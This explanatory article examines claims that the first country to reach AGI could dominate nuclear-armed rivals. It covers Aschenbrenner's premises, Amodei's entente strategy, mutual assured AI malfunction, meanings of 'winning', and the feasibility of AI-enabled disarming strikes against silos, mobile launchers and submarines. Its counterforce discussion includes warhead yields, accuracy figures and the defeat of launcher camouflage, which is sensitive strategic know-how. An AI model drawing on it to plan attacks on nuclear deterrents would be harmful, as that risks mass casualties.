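# How AGI is supposed to give one country a decisive advantage: the routes claimed in arguments for racing

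## What do supporters of racing say the first country to reach AGI would gain?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. Since 2024, some technology executives, commentators and US government advisers have argued that the United States should build it before China does. The strongest version of their argument is that the first state to reach AGI will be able to dominate all others, including those with nuclear weapons. This claim, here called the winner-takes-all conclusion, goes well beyond the ordinary expectation that the leader in an important technology grows richer and better armed. It depends on specific routes by which a lead in AI would give a state power over others.

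### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Writers in this debate use the term "AGI" loosely. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress on relations with China, defines AGI in its *2024 Report to Congress* as systems at least as good as humans across cognitive domains, and adds that they would outperform the sharpest human minds at every task. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, dismissed the term as imprecise and associated with science fiction and hype in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He prefers "powerful AI", which he pictures as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

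Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The second half of the Commission's definition describes something closer to this than to AGI. Confusing the two matters because the most dramatic military claims are about superintelligence, while the race people talk about is to AGI.

An intelligence explosion would connect the two. This is a period in which AI contributes so much to AI research that each advance speeds up the next. AI research is cognitive work, so a system that can do all cognitive work can also improve AI. Its owner can run many copies at once, each thinking faster than a person, and the better systems they design then do the next round of research. Mateusz, in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that nobody knows what conditions would start this process or what its limits are.

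Amodei's emphasis has shifted. In 2024 he expected AI to help build better AI, but thought the effect would be smaller than many people imagine, because experiments and hardware take time no matter how clever the researcher is. By January 2026 he was warning of a "runaway advantage" for whichever country first entered the loop of AI building better AI. Without a strong intelligence explosion, the first country to reach AGI would still gain a great deal from a vast supply of human-level labour, but most accounts of military dominance assume much more.

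### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that any technological lead could give one country control over Russia or China. Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from acting by convincing it that the action will probably fail or do it more harm than good. Nikita Lalwani, a former technology director at the White House National Security Council, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, explained deterrence in a November 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks. They said that for as long as nuclear deterrence has existed, fear of retaliation has made it hard for states to impose their preferences fully on nuclear-armed rivals.

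A threat to retaliate deters only if the weapons behind it would survive the enemy's first strike. A secure second strike is the assured ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. An attack on an enemy's weapons rather than its cities is called counterforce, and one that aims to leave the enemy unable to retaliate is called a disarming strike. Nuclear states guard against disarming strikes mainly through how they base their missiles.

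Silos are hardened underground shafts, each holding a missile that its crew can launch within minutes. Satellites can photograph them, so their positions are known. A silo's missile survives if the incoming warheads miss or fail, or if its owner launches it before they land, relying on warnings from satellites and radars. Silos still make an attack harder, because the attacker has to use at least one accurate warhead on each.

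Mobile launchers are heavy vehicles that carry a missile along roads or into forests and tunnels. Russia and China both rely on them. They are much easier to destroy than silos once found, and they survive by moving. A photograph a few hours old is of little use if the launcher has since driven away. To destroy a whole force of them, an attacker would have to find every launcher and track it until the attacking weapons arrived.

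Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find, because they can stay submerged for months in water that light and most radio waves barely penetrate. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, that this difficulty is central to the deterrents of three NATO countries and Russia.

The size of an arsenal is a poor guide to how well it deters. If one state owns 1,000 warheads, all in silos, and an attacker can destroy 95 per cent of them, it has 50 left to retaliate with. If a second state owns only 200 but keeps half of them on submarines that nobody can locate, it could lose everything on land and still have 100, twice as many as the first state.

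Survival is only the first hurdle. The order to fire has to reach the crews through nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders nuclear use. The missiles then have to get past any defences. As a rough sum:

warheads that land = warheads owned × share that survive × share that receive a valid order × share that penetrate defences

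An attacker who reduced any one of the last three terms to zero would cancel the deterrent. If the attacker only partly reduced all three, some warheads would still land. For example, if 10 per cent of 300 warheads survive, 90 per cent of the survivors receive the order and 80 per cent of those get through, about 22 land, enough to destroy many cities. Strategists use the term "damage limitation" for reducing the harm from retaliation without preventing it.

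Lalwani and Winter-Levy see nuclear deterrence as the central issue for AI and world power. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of the interview, AI can confer only limited dominance as long as nuclear-armed states keep a secure second-strike capability. Anyone who argues that the winner takes all has to explain how the leading country would defeat that capability or get its way despite it.

### Aschenbrenner's chain of premises

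Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has given the fullest explanation of this kind. It appears in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. The chapter is a polemic and does not number its steps, but they can be put in order:

1. AGI leads quickly to superintelligence. In a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.
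2. Superintelligence compresses military research. Billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the smartest human, would get through a century of military invention in less than a decade.
3. It multiplies production as well. Once AI solves robotics, labour becomes fully automatic and robot factories multiply, which gives the leader the capacity to build millions of interceptors and billions of drones.
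4. Armed forces without these technologies lose to forces that have them, much as Iraq's army lost to a better-equipped coalition in 1991.
5. Nuclear weapons do not save the weaker side. Better sensors find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones slip across its borders to sabotage its nuclear forces, and mass-produced interceptors stop the missiles that remain.
6. The weaker side does not catch up in time. A lead of a couple of years would be enough, and a lead of months might be.

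Therefore, Aschenbrenner concludes, states that have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

The first four premises, if true, would establish an extreme form of conventional superiority. Any claim about nuclear-armed states depends on the fifth, and the historical analogy doesn't support that premise because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Aschenbrenner supports it mostly by listing inventions that a superintelligence might produce, including some unknown means of "remotely deactivating all the nukes". He presents the result as likely rather than certain. He also concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow things down, but argues that a decisive military advantage doesn't require godlike advances. That argument is persuasive for tanks and aircraft but weaker for a nuclear deterrent, because an attacker that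 destroys nine out of ten submarines has still failed.

The sixth premise matters because a rival that reaches superintelligence soon after the leader can invent its own countermeasures, such as quieter submarines, decoys, and drones that hunt other drones. The leader therefore has to turn its research advantage into deployed weapons before the gap closes. Aschenbrenner considers this interval dangerous. In a footnote, he predicts a strong incentive to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters, the large banks of computers that run the systems, before the enemy has turned its lead into something physical, such as an impenetrable missile defence.

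He needs three more premises to get from this conclusion to a policy of racing. He argues that China can compete by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing the key algorithms or trained models. He believes that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. He thinks an arms-control treaty would collapse because every party would be tempted to rush for superintelligence in secret. He would prefer the race to end in a deal in which the United States, once its victory is certain, offers China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on dangerous technology.

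Mateusz separates the case for racing into four theses. The theoretical thesis is that some possible AI technology would give a present-day superpower a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The practical thesis is that the United States can build this technology under present conditions and soon enough to justify the cost. The third is that American dominance would be good, and the fourth is that racing remains the best policy even after rivals react. Someone could accept the account of how AI brings dominance but reject racing, or doubt it and still favour racing for modest economic reasons. Mateusz complains that the debate usually focuses on the fourth thesis and treats the other three as background assumptions.

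### Who else makes the claim, and how strongly

Amodei's 2024 essay, often cited beside Aschenbrenner's, describes a less violent path. In what he calls an "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies secures its supply of AI chips, scales up quickly and delays its adversaries' access to the same resources. It then uses its lead, even a temporary one, to build "robust military superiority", and offers to share the benefits of powerful AI with countries that support its aims. Adversaries grow more isolated until they would rather accept the offer than compete with a stronger opponent. Amodei hopes this might produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position democracies held when the Soviet Union collapsed. The plan requires rivals to stop competing, but it can work without anyone destroying their nuclear forces. Max Tegmark, a physicist who opposes the strategy, associates the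 "entente" label with the research organisation RAND as well as with Amodei, and reports that others in the same circles privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei imagines one country's military having sole control of a "country of geniuses" and compares the resulting conflict to a war between humans and mice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Amodei thought a "country of geniuses" might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. Amodei is not sure that nuclear deterrence would hold, because powerful AI might devise ways to find and strike submarines, run influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons, or mount a cyberattack on the satellites that detect launches.

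He adds two possibilities that don't involve disabling any warheads. A state might use surveillance and propaganda to take over another so gradually that a nuclear response never seems appropriate. Or an attacker might send a drone swarm and gamble that the victim would not start a nuclear war over it.

Amodei grants that all of this may prove infeasible and that the nuclear deterrent may survive, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. He also urges nuclear-armed democracies to harden their forces, while warning that nobody can know in advance which protections will work. This precautionary argument supports less than Aschenbrenner's prediction does. A small chance that AI will undermine deterrence is a good reason to protect submarines and warning satellites, but it is not a reason to expect that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest.

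In June 2026 Dario Amodei was more confident about power in general. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* called AI the likely "dominant source of military and economic power for any nation". He imagined a virtual country of 100 million geniuses that assigns ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on, and he likened a state three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. As evidence that AI already matters strategically, he cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how serious a threat frontier systems pose to cybersecurity. That evidence concerns computer networks and has no direct bearing on whether anyone can find a submarine or intercept a warhead.

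Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI interviewed senior figures in national security and met nobody who felt confident predicting the outcome. They treat decisive advantage as a possibility that depends on unanswered technical questions, including how AI's abilities grow as developers add resources. If abilities improve gradually, a small lead brings a small advantage, and the country behind has little reason to attack. An abrupt jump could make a small lead decisive and would give the country behind a much stronger motive to strike first. They say that arguments such as Aschenbrenner's rest on the abrupt case.

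They also offer a thought experiment about submarines. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, the field would gain a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. The example shows how poorly long-lived weapons suit a fast-moving science, but the tenfold figure is an assumption, and faster research need not produce a detector that works across an ocean. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary and one of the interviewees, said that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it. That is a problem for any argument that assumes rapid invention leads directly to superior force.

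*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, warns against a bid for dominance. It distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly" on power. A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents remained intact. It could use, for example, a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, electromagnetic pulse devices that burn out electronics, or advanced drones. A strategic monopoly would upset the nuclear balance. The paper suggests that it might come from a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, from AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, or from a missile defence that removes the adversary's ability to strike back.

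Hendrycks and his co-authors take the prospect of a strategic monopoly almost as seriously as Aschenbrenner does, but they advise against an outright grab for one because they expect it to provoke an attack. They argue that a state would fear for its survival if it saw a rival approaching such a monopoly, and would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, on the model of mutual assured destruction. They still want the United States to stay competitive in chips and military AI.

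Official American language is more general. The Commission's top recommendation in November 2024, quoted by The Washington Times (2024), was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The name recalls the programme that built the first atomic bomb, and so implies a weapon that changes everything for its first owner. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, made a milder case. Martina and Tong (2024) report him telling Reuters that countries first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power". Such a shift falls far short of domination, and neither the recommendation nor Helberg's remark explains how a country would overcome a rival's nuclear forces. Two commissioners were still pressing the proposal when Axios (2025) interviewed them in February 2025.

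The Commission's later publications describe broader gains and tie them less closely to reaching AGI first. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the Commission's 2025 report said that the leader in quantum computing and AI would control the encryption of the digital economy and gain breakthroughs in materials, energy and medicine. In March 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) repeated the 2024 definition of AGI, but warned that China could build an advantage in its physical economy even if export controls on chips succeed. It argued that openly available models reduce the computing power a country needs to put AI to work, and that China's factories can use them to generate industrial data that nobody else has. On this account, national power comes from using AI widely,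 and when someone first reaches AGI matters less.

### The five routes

The claims in these texts reduce to five routes from an AGI lead to dominance over a nuclear-armed rival:

1. Disarming strike: AI-guided sensors and weapons allow the leader to find and destroy the rival's silos, mobile launchers and submarines before it can use them.
2. Missile defence: accurate interceptors, built in enormous numbers by automated factories, stop the missiles that the rival manages to launch.
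3. Cyberattack on nuclear command: superhuman hacking blinds the rival's warning systems or blocks its launch orders, so that intact weapons stay where they are.
4. Economic outgrowth: automated research and labour enlarge the leader's economy so quickly that the rival can no longer match its power.
5. Technological lock-in: AI that builds better AI keeps the leader ahead for good, and the rival never acquires the means to catch up or defend itself.

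## What would it mean to win the race?

Whether any of the five routes works depends on what the leading country wants from its rival. Disarming China is a far larger task than stopping it from training one AI system, and getting other countries to adopt American technical standards might need no force at all. People use "winning" for all of these. The word has at least four meanings:

- Monopoly: being the only state with AGI, or the only state with effective military force.
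- Veto: having the power to stop other states from doing specified things, such as building their own superintelligence.
- Hegemony: setting the rules that most states follow.
- Security: being safe from domination by others.

Being ahead in AI is not on the list of goals, because a country could have the best AI for decades while its rivals carried on as before. The table shows what each goal requires when the rival has nuclear weapons.

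| Goal | What the rival must do or refrain from | How long the power must last | What would show success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Give up AGI entirely, or lose the ability to use its forces against the winner | For as long as anyone could rebuild | Inspectors find no other AGI, or the rival tries to retaliate and fails |
| Veto | Refrain from the forbidden act, even if it wants to go ahead and could | For as long as the act remains possible | The rival abandons a project it could have finished, and inspectors confirm it |
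| Hegemony | Follow the winner's rules, or tolerate a world in which most others do | Long enough for states to build industries and institutions around the rules | Most states follow the rules even when they have an alternative |
| Security | Refrain from attacking or coercing the winner | Indefinitely | Rivals try coercion and fail, or stop trying; no single event proves it |

A monopoly on a technology does not give a country a veto over what others do. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. Similarly, a country could be the only one with AGI and still be constrained by Russian missiles. A monopoly on effective force would remove that constraint, but nobody could confirm beforehand that the country had one. Lalwani asked listeners of 80,000 Hours to imagine telling a president that an AI system had located all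 of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president could test the claim only by launching the attack.

Only one country can hold a monopoly, but rivals can both be secure, and each can hold a veto over the other. In the stand-off that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, each state can sabotage the other's bid for dominance.

### A demand to shut down an AGI programme

Suppose country A leads in AI and tells country B to shut down its AGI programme. B has dozens of nuclear warheads that would survive any attack.

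To be the only state with AGI, A has to get B and every other country to close all their AGI projects, including the secret ones, and never start another. B's leaders would probably see this demand as a threat to their survival, because complying would leave them permanently dependent on A's restraint. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear-armed states depends less on which side is stronger than on which cares more and will run the greater risk of escalation. Pressure over a regime's survival or its territory is therefore the most dangerous kind. Because B has surviving warheads, A has no monopoly on effective force and can't bomb B's data centres without fear of reprisal, so B's consent matters.

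A veto requires less of B, which has to stop this programme but keeps its army, warheads and other AI systems. A could enforce the ban through threats, repeated sabotage or a treaty with inspections. It would have to keep doing so for as long as B could start again, and projects will become easier to hide if the computing power needed for AGI falls.

Leaders know what nuclear war looks like, Winter-Levy said, but nobody knows how bad it would be to live in a world where another state had won the AI race. Both governments would be comparing these two dangers, and the comparison might persuade B to give way or might equally stop A from carrying out its threat.

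A also needs a threat that still works after B has heard it. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which a state can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which rivals could neutralise if they knew about them. Suppose A has found a hidden flaw in B's launch network. If A reveals the flaw to back up a demand, B will repair it, so A can exploit it only in a surprise attack. A capability that would work in such an attack may therefore be useless for coercing another state.

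If A wants hegemony, it would offer B access to its chips, models and markets on the condition that B close its own programme. B would lose that access if it refused. B might well refuse, but A would still be the hegemon as long as most other countries built on A's systems and followed A's rules.

If A only wants security, it needs to be sure that B cannot use AGI to disarm or blackmail it. A can do much of this on its own, by making its submarines harder to find and its command networks harder to hack. It doesn't need B to shut anything down, and demanding that could make A less safe if B took the demand for the first step towards an attack.

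### Bostrom's definition and its critics

Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is a form of monopoly. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Mateusz quotes, he defined it as a lead, in technology and in other respects, sufficient to enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The definition is very demanding but leaves open what domination consists of.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that uses Bostrom's definition, lists several possibilities that the phrase could cover, which it describes as speculative. A project with superintelligence might disarm every other military power without bloodshed, which would give it a monopoly on force. It might use sabotage, persuasion or force to prevent others from developing superintelligence, which would give it a veto over their efforts. Or it might outmanoeuvre other governments so thoroughly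 that they did what it wanted without fighting.

Winter-Levy called the concept "underspecified" and said it conflates many different things. He and Lalwani had just discussed some of them: finding all of a rival's weapons, trusting the information enough to act on it, being willing to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, and getting the desired political result afterwards. A state that managed the first could still fail at any of the others.

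In the same essay, pimpale objects that Bostrom was vague about the end state, which he called a "singleton", meaning a permanent world government with only one decision-making agency. The essay proposes a more concrete test, under which an actor has a decisive advantage if it has the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while continuing to advance itself. Bostrom kept willingness separate from ability, but pimpale argues that they belong together because a weapon that its owner would never use gives no control over anyone. A plague that killed 99 per cent of humanity might be a decisive advantage for a terrorist group, but it would be useless to a democracy.

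This test is easier to apply than Bostrom's, but it describes a veto rather than domination. To connect the two, pimpale argues that a state which alone keeps advancing will eventually dominate the world. That may be true, but until the leader invents a way to counter the submarines its rivals already have, they can still retaliate. The test also conflicts with pimpale's requirement that a decisive advantage defeat at least one of the conditions on which mutual assured destruction rests. An enforceable treaty that set up a "CERN for AI", a single international project modelled on the European physics laboratory, would pass the test for the countries in charge of it. But states could sign such a treaty and keep all their nuclear weapons, so it would defeat none of those conditions.

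For Mateusz, the winner must instead be able to impose its values without causing morally unacceptable harm, and make them last. Smaller advantages would still matter a great deal. The leading country might have more bargaining power, for example, or be sure of winning a major war but only with heavy losses. Either advantage might be enough for hegemony but would not give the leader a monopoly.

### Which meaning the pro-race texts use

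Aschenbrenner uses three of the four meanings. He wants the United States to race because he fears what a dictatorship would do with superintelligence, which is an argument from security. His conclusion that states with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over the rest describes a monopoly. The deal he hopes to offer China, which would include limits on dangerous technology, is closer to a veto. Someone could share his fear of Chinese domination without wanting a monopoly or a veto, because stronger defences or an American programme level with China's might be enough to prevent it.

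Amodei's 2024 essay is mainly about hegemony, because his coalition of democracies gains followers by sharing the benefits of AI. The last stage goes beyond hegemony. He hopes the coalition's worst adversaries will "give up competing with democracies", and a nuclear-armed state that agreed to this would be giving its rivals something like a permanent veto. Mateusz treats Amodei's "robust military superiority" and Aschenbrenner's "decisive economic and military advantage" as other names for Bostrom's concept. This goes too far in Amodei's case, because his adversaries could accept the bargain and keep their deterrents. His January 2026 warnings about what a hostile state might do with powerful AI were mostly about security.

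For Hendrycks and his co-authors, who warn against seeking a monopoly, the goal is security and mutual vetoes are the means.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's call for "racing to and acquiring" AGI doesn't fit any of the four, because it doesn't say what the owner of AGI would be able to do with it. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the Commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. A security argument for racing needs that evidence because it depends on a threat. A government could argue for seeking a monopoly without it, but few would want to do so openly.

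More broadly, Mateusz complains that most advocates of racing advise getting powerful AI first but don't say what to do next. Amodei is an exception, because he describes what the leading coalition would offer and what it would ask in return.

### Official American goals

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Trump. He says global competitors are racing to exploit technologies that could reshape the balance of power, so the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This goal goes beyond security, since a country can be safe from its competitors as long as it keeps them from dominating it. Being unchallenged would require having no serious competitor at all, which is close to monopoly, and the statement contains no argument for that larger goal.

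The plan's introduction describes something closer to hegemony. In it, the White House says that whoever owns the biggest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits", and compares the effort to winning the space race. That quotation comes from the text that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated for *Noteworthy* (2025). The White House's *AI Action Plan* website has "economic and security benefits" instead. The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon but kept its rockets, space programme and nuclear missiles, so a similar victory in AI would leave a rival's nuclear deterrent intact.

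*Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), a White House executive order from the same month, also describes hegemony. It calls for the worldwide adoption of American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models". The policy could succeed elsewhere even if China rejected all of these.

Later statements still use the language of dominance, but with various meanings. The aim stated in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) is that the United States "continues to dominate globally". The word "continues" implies that the United States already dominates, although Russia and China both have working nuclear deterrents, so dominance in this sense does not require the ability to disarm other countries.

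In August 2026 the administration issued its National Security Science and Technology Strategy, the first White House document with that title since 1995, according to Lawfare. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises the strategy as setting three priorities for battlefield dominance (undersea technology, space, and AI and autonomy) and tying them to deterrence in the Indo-Pacific. Battlefield dominance is close to a monopoly on force, but the strategy seeks it for the sake of security. It refers to "deterring attack and prevailing in conflict" against "sophisticated and capable adversaries", in a passage quoted in *White House Tech Strategy Lists Navy Submarines As Top Priority* (Gertz, 2026). A government that expected AI to give it a monopoly on force would have less reason to plan for adversaries who remain capable.

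Official use of the term "super intelligence" adds to the confusion. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order kept the existing legal definition of AI but gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). An official who talks about winning the race in super intelligence may therefore mean ordinary AI, rather than the systems far beyond human ability that Aschenbrenner's argument depends on.

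*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the president's "super intelligence" task force, said in October that "we need to win". He also said that America must stay ahead while finding a safe path forward. Staying ahead is a position in the race, and it doesn't specify anything that China would have to do or stop doing. The administration's recent initiatives include a dialogue with China, according to *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (IANS, 2026). Talks make most sense if the administration expects China to go on building AI.

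### A benign winner and world government

A country that races only for security might still end up with a monopoly. According to Forethought's note, someone has to decide what the first AGI will obey, and by default the project's governing board would have the final say over it and the systems it goes on to build. If a large enough intelligence explosion followed and no outsider intervened quickly, that board would control something more powerful than every government.

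The winner would have to decide how the world should be run, even if it had no wish to rule. It could publish the trained models or hand them to political leaders, but that would also be its decision.

How likely this is depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, and how much the project depends on outside suppliers. A private company is the least likely to reach this position, because its own government could take it over first. Other countries could restrain a national project by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make chips, until it gave them access to the models.

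The note tentatively suggests that a coalition of democracies should run any project that might become a world government. The coalition would work under an agreement with an expiry date, as the founders of the satellite consortium Intelsat did. Each member's share of the votes would be fixed in advance, since a country could otherwise gain power by creating digital citizens.

Countries outside the coalition should receive large benefits and "credible reassurances" that the project will respect their sovereignty. Without those, they would have reason to steal the models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack.

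Such reassurances are hard to give, because nobody could punish a winner with complete dominance for breaking its word. The winner could make its promise more believable by letting other states keep nuclear forces that would survive an attack, but it would then give up its monopoly on force.

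## Could AGI let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they are used?

A disarming strike is the most direct of the five routes. The attacker would have to destroy silos, mobile launchers and submarines at almost the same moment. AI might help with all three, but the obstacles are very different for each.

### Pimpale's six requirements

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that AI could make such a strike practical in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026). He also wrote *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. In his account an attacker has to meet six requirements at once:

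1. Suppress launch on warning, so that the rival can't fire while the attacking missiles are still in the air.
2. Find and destroy the rival's missile submarines.
3. Find and destroy its mobile launchers.
4. Destroy all of its silos.
5. Intercept any missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, meaning leaders' reluctance to start a nuclear war in which fallout alone could kill tens of millions.

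Pimpale thinks these requirements have protected deterrence because meeting them all has been too expensive, and he expects AI to cut the cost by the mid-2030s. His longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, assumes a country well ahead of its rival, with AI that does most programming and routine office work and helps engineers design hardware. It does not assume superintelligence, and it requires much less than Aschenbrenner's argument does.

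Success on one requirement can make up for weakness on another. For example, a good missile defence could stop the missiles from a few launchers that the attacker missed, and a cyberattack that delayed the rival's response would give the attacker more time to find them.

Pimpale believes a surprise attack in peacetime would have the best chance. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations, and most nuclear states have only a fraction of their submarines at sea, so the attacker would have only a handful of hidden targets to find. But preparing the attack would take months and involve several branches of the armed forces. If the rival noticed, it would disperse its launchers and submarines, making them far harder to find. Pimpale calls this coordination problem by far the biggest uncertainty in striking before a rival can respond.

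Lalwani and Winter-Levy, who wrote about the same question in *Foreign Affairs*, are more sceptical. They told 80,000 Hours that AI will probably make hidden weapons easier to find. But an attacker would need to be almost certain of success, and they think a state that cares about its deterrent can usually create enough doubt to prevent an attack, often with simple equipment.

### Silos

An attacker already knows where the silos are but needs almost a direct hit to destroy one, so the claim is that AI would help by making missiles more accurate. Pimpale expects missile guidance to improve quickly because much of the work is signal processing and software.

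Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half its warheads land. According to Pimpale, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press noted in 2017 that many countries already had short- and medium-range missiles with a radius of 50 metres, although no intercontinental missile was that accurate. A missile with a 50-metre radius could destroy a hardened silo with a 5-kiloton warhead, and one with a radius of 10 to 15 metres would need only 0.3 kilotons. Cold War planners used warheads of hundreds of kilotons to make up for poor aim.

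Smaller warheads also matter to the nuclear taboo because they could kill far fewer people. Large warheads that explode at ground level throw up radioactive debris, which the wind carries to cities far from the silos. In a 1986 simulation that Pimpale cites, half-megaton warheads aimed at American silos killed 100,000 to 200,000 people immediately and between 2.2 and 14.9 million through fallout. He thinks very small, very accurate warheads could reduce deaths from a whole strike to tens of thousands. That may be optimistic, because the strike would also have to hit bomber bases, many of which are near cities. In the same simulation, attacks on those bases killed 4.2 to 6.7 million people immediately, though smaller warheads would reduce that number.

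The threat to missile silos depends little on AGI. In 1983 a secret American study concluded that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. If the missiles had been 99 per cent effective, about 14 silos would have survived.

Attacking silos also takes many warheads. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supports the American missile force, argues in *America's Strategic Deterrent* that only multiple strikes by powerful warheads can reliably destroy a silo. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of 300 silos would use 600. That is about as many as China has in total, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay on AI and deterrence. Better accuracy would allow smaller warheads, but the attacker would still need at least one per silo.

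The defender can build more silos, so that the attacker needs more warheads, or prepare to launch its own missiles before the attack arrives. But Pimpale warns that a country with a large AI lead might build the extra warheads for less than its rival spends on the extra silos.

### Mobile launchers

Crews hide mobile launchers under bridges, in tunnels or beneath camouflage netting, and move them at night or under cloud cover. China would not face this problem if it attacked the United States, which has no such launchers.

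Satellites with synthetic aperture radar can image the ground at night and through cloud. The radar combines echoes collected along the satellite's path into a detailed picture, and Pimpale reports that even commercial versions can now pick out a moving vehicle the size of a truck. These satellites pass over any given region about every half hour. A truck crew that knows the timetable can take shelter during each pass and drive in between, but a dense enough constellation would leave no gaps. The United States plans a satellite system for tracking moving ground targets, with the first launches in 2028.

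AI would mainly help by interpreting the images. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Photographs of launchers on parade in Beijing could help train software to recognise them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that drones could keep launchers under constant watch while algorithms combined their pictures with other intelligence. Pimpale is more sceptical about drones, because Russian and Chinese air defences could shoot most of them down.

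Faster analysis helps because the area to search grows with the square of the delay. An hour after a satellite photographs it, a launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the area is about 140 square kilometres. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, which reduces both figures. Winter-Levy said that in most unclassified models the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so the attacker needs fewer warheads if the area is smaller.

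One of the simplest countermeasures he mentioned is to drive faster. By the same calculation, doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could be in. Lalwani described others from a recent paper by Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear policy researcher, including nets over roads and decoy vehicles that look and behave like launchers. If a country with 100 launchers adds 400 convincing decoys, the attacker has to track and perhaps strike 500 vehicles.

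Pimpale accepts that these methods work. Drawing on the same paper, he explains that a metal mesh with fine enough holes blocks radar, as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves. Adding a layer of opaque cloth would also block ordinary cameras. He thinks a government could cover a few hundred miles of remote road within months.

An attacker might then use satellite lasers to detect engine exhaust seeping through the mesh. The defender could seal and ventilate the tunnels or power its launchers with electricity. By then, Pimpale argues, the defender would have turned a cheap force that could hide on ordinary roads into an expensive network of fixed shelters, much like those the United States considered for the MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s.

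He still thinks destroying launchers is the most achievable part of a disarming strike, provided the attack comes before the covers go up. Many launchers would probably survive if the defender had finished its tunnels. An attacker would therefore want to keep any improvement in its tracking secret, and AI may make this easier. Winter-Levy pointed out that rivals can see new satellites and sensors, but not software that gets more out of existing data. China might keep relying on old methods of hiding that no longer work. The safest response would be to build covers and decoys before there is proof they are needed.

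### Submarines

Sound is the main way to find a submarine, but only low frequencies travel far through water, and the ocean distorts them. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Commercial shipping is adding background noise, and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming seas are shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

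According to Tom Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), American missile submarines disperse across tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific and rely on being almost impossible to find. Russia and China keep theirs nearer home, in areas called bastions, where aircraft, minefields, seabed sensors and attack submarines can protect them. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists counted 11 Russian missile submarines in 2023, and Stefanick expects China to have about eight. The United States keeps a larger share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China does.

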